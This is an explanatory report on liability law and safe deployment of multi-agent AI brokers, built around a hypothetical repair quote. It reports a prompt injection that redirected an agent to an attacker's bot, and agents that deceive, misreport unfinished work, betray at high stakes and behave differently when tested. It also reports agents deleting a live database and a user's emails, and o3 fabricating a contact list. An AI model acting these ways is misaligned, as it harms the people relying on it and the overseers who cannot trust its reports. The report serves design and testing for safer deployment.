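An employer is usually liable for what employees do wrong in the course of their work, a rule known as respondeat superior. Srinivasan argues that this rule stops working when agents delegate across companies, because nobody authorised the particular chain of delegation. This is less of a problem when the platform chose its own suppliers. If the platform engages another company to summarise quotes, that company may count as the platform's subagent, and the platform may be liable for its mistakes. But if the platform's broker finds the summariser in an open registry, the summariser's owner may count as an independent business, and the platform usually isn't liable for the mistakes of independent businesses.

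Negligence doesn't require an agency relationship. Under US law on negligent misstatement, a business that supplies false information to guide someone else's transaction can be liable for the resulting financial loss. The claimant must show that the business was careless and that relying on the information was reasonable. A half-truth can count as false, so the platform could not defend the summary merely by pointing out that the price it gave was right.

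Whether the platform was careless would depend largely on its testing. If tests had shown that the broker regularly lost conditions, the platform would struggle to call the loss unforeseeable. Ben could also call the platform careless if it had never tested the broker. The platform's contract for the underlying model may help him too. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to warn their users that factual statements may be false or incomplete and need checking. If the platform ran its broker on an Anthropic model and never gave Ben that warning, he could use the omission as evidence of carelessness. If it did warn him, it could argue that his reliance was unreasonable.

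Ana would have a weaker claim in negligence. Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss when the claimant has no contract with the defendant, partly because one careless act could otherwise lead to claims from almost anyone. One exception is *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), in which the California Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor for business it lost when he took too long to renovate its rented space at an airport. The landlord had hired the contractor, so the restaurant had no contract with him. Ana is in a similar position, but the restaurant's complaint was about delay. The repair contractor had disclosed the exclusion, so Ana would first have to show that putting it in a note to an attachment was careless.

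### Product liability

A product liability claim targets a defect in the product and often doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed in 2025. The proposed AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products nationwide (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

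The maker of a non-defective component generally isn't liable for a defect in the finished product unless it was substantially involved in putting the parts together. In the repair, the language model would be a component and the platform the assembler. Srinivasan points out that this doctrine assumes someone chose the parts in advance. When an agent picks another company's agent during a task, a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer "assembled" a combination it never saw.

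In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, whether users install it or reach it over the internet. Claimants sue under the national laws that implement it. For a person injured by a defective broker, it has several advantages over US law:

- The developer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.
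- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

But the directive wouldn't compensate Ben and Ana for the $2,100. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that people don't use exclusively for work, and the hotel bills and the cost of idle workers are purely financial losses. It would matter if the broker had left out an instruction to keep the house empty during dusty work and Ana had an asthma attack. The platform could still argue that the defect was in the summary's content, since the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. Ana would reply that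 the software that produced the summary was defective. A broker already in service before 9 December generally falls under the 1985 directive, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

### Several wrongdoers and missing proof

If Ben can show that the contractor and the platform were both careless and that both contributed to the loss, he doesn't have to prove that either was the only cause. In California, each wrongdoer can owe all of an economic loss like the $2,100, minus any share due to the claimant's own fault. For non-economic harm, such as pain, each owes only its own share. Many other states also apply that limit to some or all economic losses.

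The harder problem is showing what each company did. Srinivasan argues that without a record of the instructions and data that passed between agents, a claimant would find this nearly impossible, and a court would have no evidence for dividing fault.

Courts have occasionally relaxed this burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired in the same direction and one shot hit a third man in the eye. He could not prove who had fired it, so California's supreme court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. Ben could use this argument if he knew that either the platform or its summarising supplier had dropped the exclusion. But he would first have to prove that both had been careless. In *Summers*, both men were known to have fired, whereas if a log is missing, Ben may be unable to tell which of the two companies handled the exclusion at all.

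### What supplier contracts leave to the platform

The platform can owe Ben money that it cannot recover from the company that made the model. Anthropic's terms make the business customer responsible for deciding whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. They provide the service "as is", without promising accuracy. They generally limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and they exclude indirect losses. Anthropic promises to defend customers only against some intellectual property claims by outsiders.

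Suppose the platform pays $6,000 a year for the model and owes landlords $1,050 in compensation for each of 200 dropped conditions. It would owe $210,000 in total but could recover at most $6,000 from the model's maker, even if the compensation counted as a direct loss. The contract therefore gives the platform a strong reason to test the broker before using it, but gives the model's maker less reason to reduce omissions.

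These terms bind Anthropic and its customer. Ben and Ana didn't agree to them, so the terms don't take away any rights they have under the general law. However, a direct negligence claim against Anthropic would face an obstacle because the loss is purely financial.

The position changes if Ben buys an agent himself. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions its agents take and the content they share on users' behalf. Users must also set limits, review actions and monitor their accounts. If Ben's approval agent ran under these terms, he could hardly complain to OpenAI that the agent had accepted $7,400 without reading the quote. An older OpenAI services agreement similarly makes a business responsible for what members of the public do when they use its application.

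A contractor that runs an OpenAI "Business Agent", a chatbot for its own customers, also gives up some claims against OpenAI. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that the original terms appeared to release OpenAI from a much wider range of disputes, possibly including copyright. After Digiday asked about the terms, OpenAI limited the release on 18 November 2026 to claims arising from the Business Agent.

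Meta went further in draft terms that it has not put into effect. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026) reports that the draft made business customers entirely responsible for AI errors and gave them no way to negotiate. Advertisers would have been "solely responsible" even for changes made by features that Meta switched on automatically, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026). The existing advertising terms make advertisers responsible for AI output that they themselves decide to use or publish. Meta's *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) confirms that the new terms are on hold and that Meta plans further consultation in early 2027. The delay followed news publishers' objections to a separate clause on web crawling, so it does not mean that Meta has abandoned the clause on AI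 errors.

### Public rules and pending bills

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The letting platform would normally be both the provider and the deployer of its broker, while the company that made the model would be a provider of a general-purpose model. Srinivasan warns that responsibility gets spread across these roles when an agent calls another provider's tool during a task.

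The Act doesn't give Ben a right to compensation. It requires logs for high-risk systems, but that requirement does not yet apply, and a repair broker would probably not count as high-risk. A proposed AI liability directive would have made fault easier to prove in national courts, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Singapore published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic AI. It recommends limiting an agent's powers in advance and allocating responsibilities among the people and companies involved. The framework is voluntary, so breaching it does not by itself create a claim, but a claimant might cite it as evidence of what a careful operator does.

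As of 9 November 2026, Dickinson Wright had found no US federal statute on liability for AI agents. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October, would create one for hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Existing hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is already testing California's hacking law in a suit against OpenAI.

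The bill closest to dual agency is Senator Mark Warner's, which he introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A June summary from his office (2026) proposes that AI agents owe a duty of loyalty to their user. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that the draft would stop large platforms from deploying "double agents", assistants that appear to help the user but serve the platform. The draft defines a large platform as one with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. It would also let users appoint an independent agent to deal with the platform for them.

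A duty of loyalty to one user is hard to apply to a broker that serves two. If a similar rule applied to letting platforms, Ana and Ben might each need their own agent, or would have to consent to sharing one. The draft mainly addresses conflicts between the user and the platform, so it offers little guidance on conflicts between two users.

| Bill | What it would change | Would it help Ben recover his loss? |
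|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Liability for hacking by AI agents | No, because nobody hacked anything |
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | AI systems count as products | Possibly, if courts treat the omission as a defect and allow claims for financial loss |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Loyalty to the user and access to large platforms | Only if the letting platform falls within its scope |
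| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Federal guidelines for tracking and monitoring agents | Not directly, though better records could help him prove a claim |

The guidelines in the last bill would also cover how to verify who built an agent (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A House draft released on 7 October would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

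### Proposals for dividing liability

Srinivasan wants legislators to specify how to assign liability when agents from several developers combine without a human choosing the combination. She lists three possibilities but does not choose among them.

Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole amount from any liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others. This gives the platform a reason to check its contractors' finances, require insurance and keep records that prove their share of the liability. The platform may also exclude small contractors that could not pay. A contractor that expects the platform to pay first may take less care.

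Under proportional liability, each party pays only for its own share of the fault, so a small supplier doesn't have to insure against everyone else's mistakes, and each company gains directly from improving its own agent. But the claimant has to pursue every company separately and bears the share of any company that cannot pay. Companies can exploit this by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets.

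The third proposal is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. Ben would know whom to sue, and the developer would have a strong reason to keep good logs, because it would need them to show that someone else was responsible. But the developer might refuse to work with agents it cannot monitor, even good ones, or redesign its broker as a matchmaker to escape the rule.

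The presumption may also fall on the wrong company. If a software house built the broker and the platform runs it, the software house is the developer, but the platform chooses the contractors, writes the instructions and decides whether Ben receives the original quote. A presumption against the operator would put pressure on the party that can prevent most of a broker's failures. Neither presumption works when agents meet as equals on an open network with no orchestrator.

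Srinivasan also proposes mandatory logs at every handoff and a verifiable identity for every agent. Both would help with all three allocation rules. Her logs would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A broker's logs should also record which principal the broker was acting for and what authority it relied on, as in the handoff record for Ben's summary.

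### Who pays the $2,100

Suppose Ben has reimbursed Ana for her $900 hotel bill and paid the contractor $1,200 for the idle crew. An arbiter assigns 50% of the fault to the platform for the summary, 30% to the contractor for the obscure note, and 20% to Ben because his approval agent never asked for the original. These percentages are judgements of fault, so they need not match an equal split among the causes. Of the $2,100 total, the platform's share is $1,050, the contractor's is $630 and Ben's is $420.

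The table shows how much of the loss Ben would bear. In the first three rows, good records prove everyone's share. In the last row, nobody kept the messages.

| Situation | Joint and several | Proportional | Proportional, with a presumption against the platform |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both companies can pay | $420 | $420 | $420 |
| Contractor is insolvent | $420 | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| Platform is insolvent | $420 | $1,470 | $1,470 |
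| No usable records | $2,100 | $2,100 | $0 |

Joint and several liability protects Ben against insolvency and the presumption protects him against missing evidence, so legislators could combine them. In the last row, Ben recovers everything because, without records, the platform cannot prove his own 20% either. This is generous to him, but it gives the platform a reason to keep the messages.

Some laws limit joint and several liability when the claimant was partly at fault. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute, the remaining parties divide an insolvent party's share in proportion to their own fault. If the contractor could not pay its $630, the platform would take on $450 of it and Ben $180, bringing the platform's total to $1,500 and Ben's to $600.

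These rules help Ben only if he can prove that the platform lost the exclusion, and for that he needs the quote and the summary. In California he could sue in small-claims court, which hears individuals' claims of up to $12,500 without lawyers. That keeps the cost down, but he would have little access to the platform's documents before the hearing. A contractual right to the handoff record would be worth more to him than a favourable rule on dividing the loss.

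The platform's contract may also limit what Ben can recover. Suppose its terms cap liability at its commission, 5% of the quote. If the cap is valid, the platform pays only $370 of its $1,050. Courts don't enforce every cap, and consumers often have more protection than businesses, so the result could depend on whether Ben counts as a consumer or as a business that rents out houses.

If Ben had not repaid Ana, she would have to recover the $900 herself. Her tenancy agreement may entitle her to the money from Ben, regardless of who lost the exclusion. She could also claim against the platform under its terms of use, if they include any promise to her. She has no contract with the contractor or the model's maker, and a negligence claim against either would need an exception like the one in *J'Aire*. If Ben is insolvent and the platform's terms include no promise to tenants, Ana may have to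 pay for the hotel herself, even though she had no part in the mistakes.

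## Conditions under which a broker is safe to use

Liability rules determine who pays after a loss, and Ana could still have to pay the hotel bill. A platform has more control before a loss, when it decides whether a job needs a broker and what the broker may do. The right choice depends largely on who runs the other agents.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that deal with each other.

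Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from the institute, gives the example of a personnel agent that works with an IT agent and a payroll agent to process a new employee. The employer can change any of them.

In federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which they negotiate or accept from a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common framework. The letting platform belongs in this tier if Ben and the contractor have both accepted its terms for their agents.

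In open environments, no authority covers all the agents. An organisation may not know who owns the agent it is dealing with, or even whether it is dealing with an agent.

| Control | One organisation | Several organisations under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a faulty agent | The organisation | The agent's owner, whom the rules can oblige to act | The agent's owner, if willing |
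| Undoing an action | The organisation | Both parties, under a cancellation rule | Both parties, if the other one cooperates |
| Joining the logs | The organisation | The participants, if the rules require it | Volunteers only |
| Testing all the agents together | The organisation | The participants, in a joint exercise | Nobody |
| Restricting one's own agent | The organisation | Each organisation | Each organisation |

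Only the last control is fully available to an organisation in every tier, so a design that relies on the others can become unsafe when the broker is used in a different setting. Suppose a firm builds a scheduling broker that trusts every message, reads everyone's calendar and leaves staff to correct its mistakes. This is defensible inside the firm, because the senders are colleagues, leaked information stays within the firm and anyone can move a meeting. If the firm then lets the same broker order equipment from unknown sellers' agents, a sender may be an attacker, leaked information cannot be taken back, and the firm cannot cancel an order on its own.

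A system can also change tier without anyone deciding that it should. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers or suppliers becomes a multi-agent system as soon as one of them uses an agent to reply. An outsider can also redirect an agent. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated a prompt injection that made an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages through it from an attacker's Telegram bot. A platform can prevent this by letting its broker contact only addresses on an approved list.

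Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own authority as an organisation, including a division or a team within a company. A broker between two departments that compete for the same budget may therefore need agreed rules as well.

### Six conditions that lower the risk

The expected loss from one message is roughly

p(1 − c)L

where p is the probability that the message is wrong or harmful, c is the probability that someone catches the problem in time, and L is the loss if nobody does. Suppose a broker drops an exclusion from one quote in 50, the recipient notices three times in ten, and each unnoticed omission costs $2,100. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.7 × $2,100, or $29.40 a quote. If the recipient noticed nine times in ten, it would fall to $4.20.

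When the principals' interests are compatible, p is lower, because people who want the same result have little reason to exaggerate or to plant instructions in a document. When their interests conflict, there are deliberate errors as well as accidental ones. An agent may also deceive others without its owner asking it to, for example by claiming to have finished a job when it hasn't. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent behaves well until the stakes are highest and then breaks its word. So if a contractor's agent has handled ten small repairs without trouble, that is only weak evidence of how it will behave on a large one.

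Content that the recipient can check raises c. Ben can see whether a quote excludes asbestos removal if he has the quote. He would find it harder to check whether $7,400 is a good price, even if he had every document.

Reversible actions reduce L. Reversal takes preparation even when only one organisation is involved. Reid and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database and a personal agent that deleted the e-mails of Meta's alignment director. A recent backup could have allowed the data to be restored in either case. Between organisations, a backup doesn't help if the other side has already shipped the goods or sent a crew.

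A broker with little private information has less to leak. Reid and colleagues recommend giving agents only the information they are authorised to pass on. Under that rule, Ana would tell the broker that the house must be empty during dusty work, without mentioning her asthma. But the broker could not suggest an alternative that suits her condition, such as sealing off one room.

Narrow authority caps L, but a spending limit doesn't prevent a bad deal below that limit, such as the one Ben's agent approved. Restricting the kind of deal would have been more useful, for example by letting the agent approve only quotes without exclusions.

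A named operator that can pay shifts L away from people like Ana. The operator, which chose the design, then has a financial reason to reduce p. A shell company with no assets has no such reason, even if the terms clearly name it.

Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. A scheduling broker can be safe to use despite frequent mistakes if each one wastes only ten minutes. A shared broker is a bad choice when the parties' interests conflict, the recipient cannot check the content and nobody can undo the result, because the probability of an error (p) is then high, the chance of catching it (c) is close to zero and the loss (L) is not reduced.

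### What happened when agents traded real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Each person had a separate agent and a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

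The researchers also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People did not notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. They rated them 4.05 and 4.06 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once the researchers adjusted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

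A human check helps only with facts the person can judge. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one they already had. A request for approval would probably have stopped that purchase, since the owner would have seen the mistake at once. It would have helped people whose agents accepted poor prices less, because they had nothing to compare those prices with.

The participants were colleagues in one office who volunteered and traded mostly cheap items, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Anthropic also says the experiment does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents. But stronger models have had an advantage elsewhere too. Reid and colleagues cite *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which buyer and seller agents negotiated over real consumer products and more capable agents got significantly better outcomes.

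Larger commercial deployments exist, but their results are harder to find. Reid and colleagues name Pactum, whose agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, and HappyRobot, whose agents negotiate freight rates for companies such as DHL. They give no error rates or dispute counts for either. Both companies' agents still negotiate mostly with people, so neither deployment shows how two companies' agents would fare against each other.

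### Choosing between a broker and its alternatives

A full broker matches the parties, rewrites their messages and may commit them to a deal. Each alternative removes or divides one of those functions, with drawbacks that depend on the job.

| Alternative | Cost when scheduling within one firm | Cost when passing quotes between known firms | Cost when negotiating with unknown agents |
|---|---|---|---|
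| Matchmaker | People have to arrange the time themselves | The parties lose their anonymity and a shared record | Each party faces a possibly hostile agent directly |
| Broker that forwards originals unchanged | Colleagues see private reasons for being busy | The buyer has more to read and compare | Injected instructions arrive intact |
| One broker per principal | More messages, and more failed tasks | Each firm pays for an agent, and no agent sees both sides | The party with the weaker agent gets worse terms |
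| Human at the point of commitment | Everyone has to answer an invitation | Approval waits for office hours | Offers may expire, and the person may be unable to judge them |

For scheduling within one firm, a full broker is reasonable if it sees only when people are free, not why they are busy. It should still ask each person to accept the invitation. Suppose accepting takes eight people five seconds each, or 40 seconds in total, and a failed meeting wastes 15 minutes for each of them, or two hours in total. If one proposed time in five is wrong, about the failure rate of the best model in Yang and colleagues' meeting test, skipping this step would waste an average of 24 minutes of their combined time per meeting.

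For quotes between known firms, the broker should forward the original with a summary for convenience. Sellers' interests differ from the buyer's, but contracts can require definite terms and a cancellation period. A matchmaker is enough for a buyer who needs one quote a year and can read it. A buyer who handles hundreds needs help comparing them, and can require human approval only for expensive jobs and unusual terms. If the firms then bargain over the price, they should use separate agents, because a shared broker would know both sides' limits.

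Negotiation with unknown agents fails most of the conditions. A shared broker would make it worse because neither side has a reason to trust the broker's operator. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty in an open environment as potentially hostile. An organisation that still wants to take part should use its own agent, withhold its private limits from that agent, and let a person make the final commitment.

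A broker agent may be poor at recognising a bad counterparty. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated a market where sellers knew more than buyers, and found that some buyer agents kept approaching sellers when the buyers would have earned more by staying out.

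Reviews from other agents are also unreliable, because one person can run many agents that praise each other. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. If those people own all the agents, they have an average of about 88 each.

Avoiding the open environment may be simpler. A matchmaker could find the unknown contractor, and the platform could then check its identity and insurance and have it sign the terms before any agent negotiates. This delays the first job and excludes some good contractors, but later jobs take place under agreed rules.

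### Testing a system that nobody can fully inspect

Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail when they work together, so the parties need to test them in combination. The platform can inspect its own broker, but not the contractor's agent or Ben's.

In a joint exercise, each organisation connects its agent to a shared test environment with invented jobs and no real money. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents that can take only a few actions, then adding more. The organisations share the results without having to reveal how their agents work. They may be reluctant to expose weaknesses to a trading partner, so the agreement should require them to take part. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is building a public version, due to open in early 2027. Some teams' agents will try to run successful organisations, while other teams earn rewards for demonstrating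 weaknesses.

If the other parties won't take part or are still unknown, the platform can build simulated counterparties, though these are only as realistic as its guesses about other companies' agents. Using copies of its own broker is the cheapest method and probably the least informative, because the copies share its blind spots. Different models also make some of the same mistakes. A study of more than 350 language models found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The simulated counterparties should therefore run on several models, and the platform should instruct some of them to lie.

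Seeded errors are faults that testers introduce on purpose, such as a delayed reply, a corrupted summary or two tools that contradict each other. Testers then check whether the system stops the fault or spreads it. They can also use seeded errors to estimate how many faults a human reviewer misses. Suppose they add 20 summaries with missing exclusions to a month's work, and the reviewer catches 12 of them, or 60%. If the reviewer also caught 30 genuine omissions that month, there were probably about 50, of which 20 got through. This assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Giving reviewers unlimited time on a sample shows whether they miss errors because they are overloaded.

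Some failures appear only in long runs. In the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A test with one question per agent could not have revealed this failure. Models in Yang and colleagues' experiments also kept secrets less well as conversations went on, so tests of a broker should last as long as its real conversations.

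A test without failures also proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 clean trials, the broker could still fail as much as about 1% of the time. On 10,000 quotes a year, that would mean 100 failures, costing $210,000 at $2,100 each. In general, n clean trials rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n, so lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

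The trials must also be independent. If the 300 quotes are 30 rewordings of each of ten originals, and the broker handles every rewording of an original alike, the test amounts to ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

A 1% failure rate on ordinary quotes offers little reassurance against a hostile contractor, who will search for a message that works and then send it every time. An agent may also behave well only when it detects a test. Testers can look for this by changing only the stated conditions, for instance by telling the agent that it is in real use. Although one bad result proves that an agent can misbehave, no number of good results can rule it out.

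Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of competitors but faces dozens six months later. The platform should repeat its tests periodically and whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

### The repair under the six conditions

| Condition | How the repair measured up | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
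| Compatible interests | Everyone wanted the work done, but Ben and the contractor differed on price, and Ana and Ben could differ on the date | Keep price negotiations out of the shared broker, and agree in advance how to settle the date |
| Content the recipient can check | Ben's agent received only the summary | Send the contractor's quote with a separate list of exclusions |
| Reversible actions | Nobody could recover the crew's idle time | Let Ben cancel free of charge until the crew sets out |
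| Little private information | The broker knew about Ana's asthma and Ben's $9,000 ceiling | Ana asks only for an empty house, and Ben keeps his ceiling to himself |
| Narrow authority | Ben's agent could approve any terms up to $8,000 | The agent refers every quote with exclusions to Ben |
| A named operator that can pay | The platform was known, but a liability cap at its 5% commission would leave $680 of its $1,050 share unpaid | Raise the cap and insure the difference |

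Ben's ceiling is the easiest problem to fix. The broker had authority to spend only $8,000, so it never needed to know that he would go to $9,000. If a quote fell between the two figures, the broker could ask him.

If Ben had seen the quote and the list of exclusions, he could have ordered an asbestos inspection before booking the crew. A matchmaker would also have brought him the original quote, but if his agent compared only the price with his limit, it would still have approved the quote. So in addition to the document, he needed a rule that made his agent stop before approving it.

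The platform could use the broker for only part of the job. It could let the contractor send the quote straight to Ben and have the broker arrange the visit, since that requires a time that suits Ana, Ben and the crew, and a mistake is easy to correct until the crew sets out.
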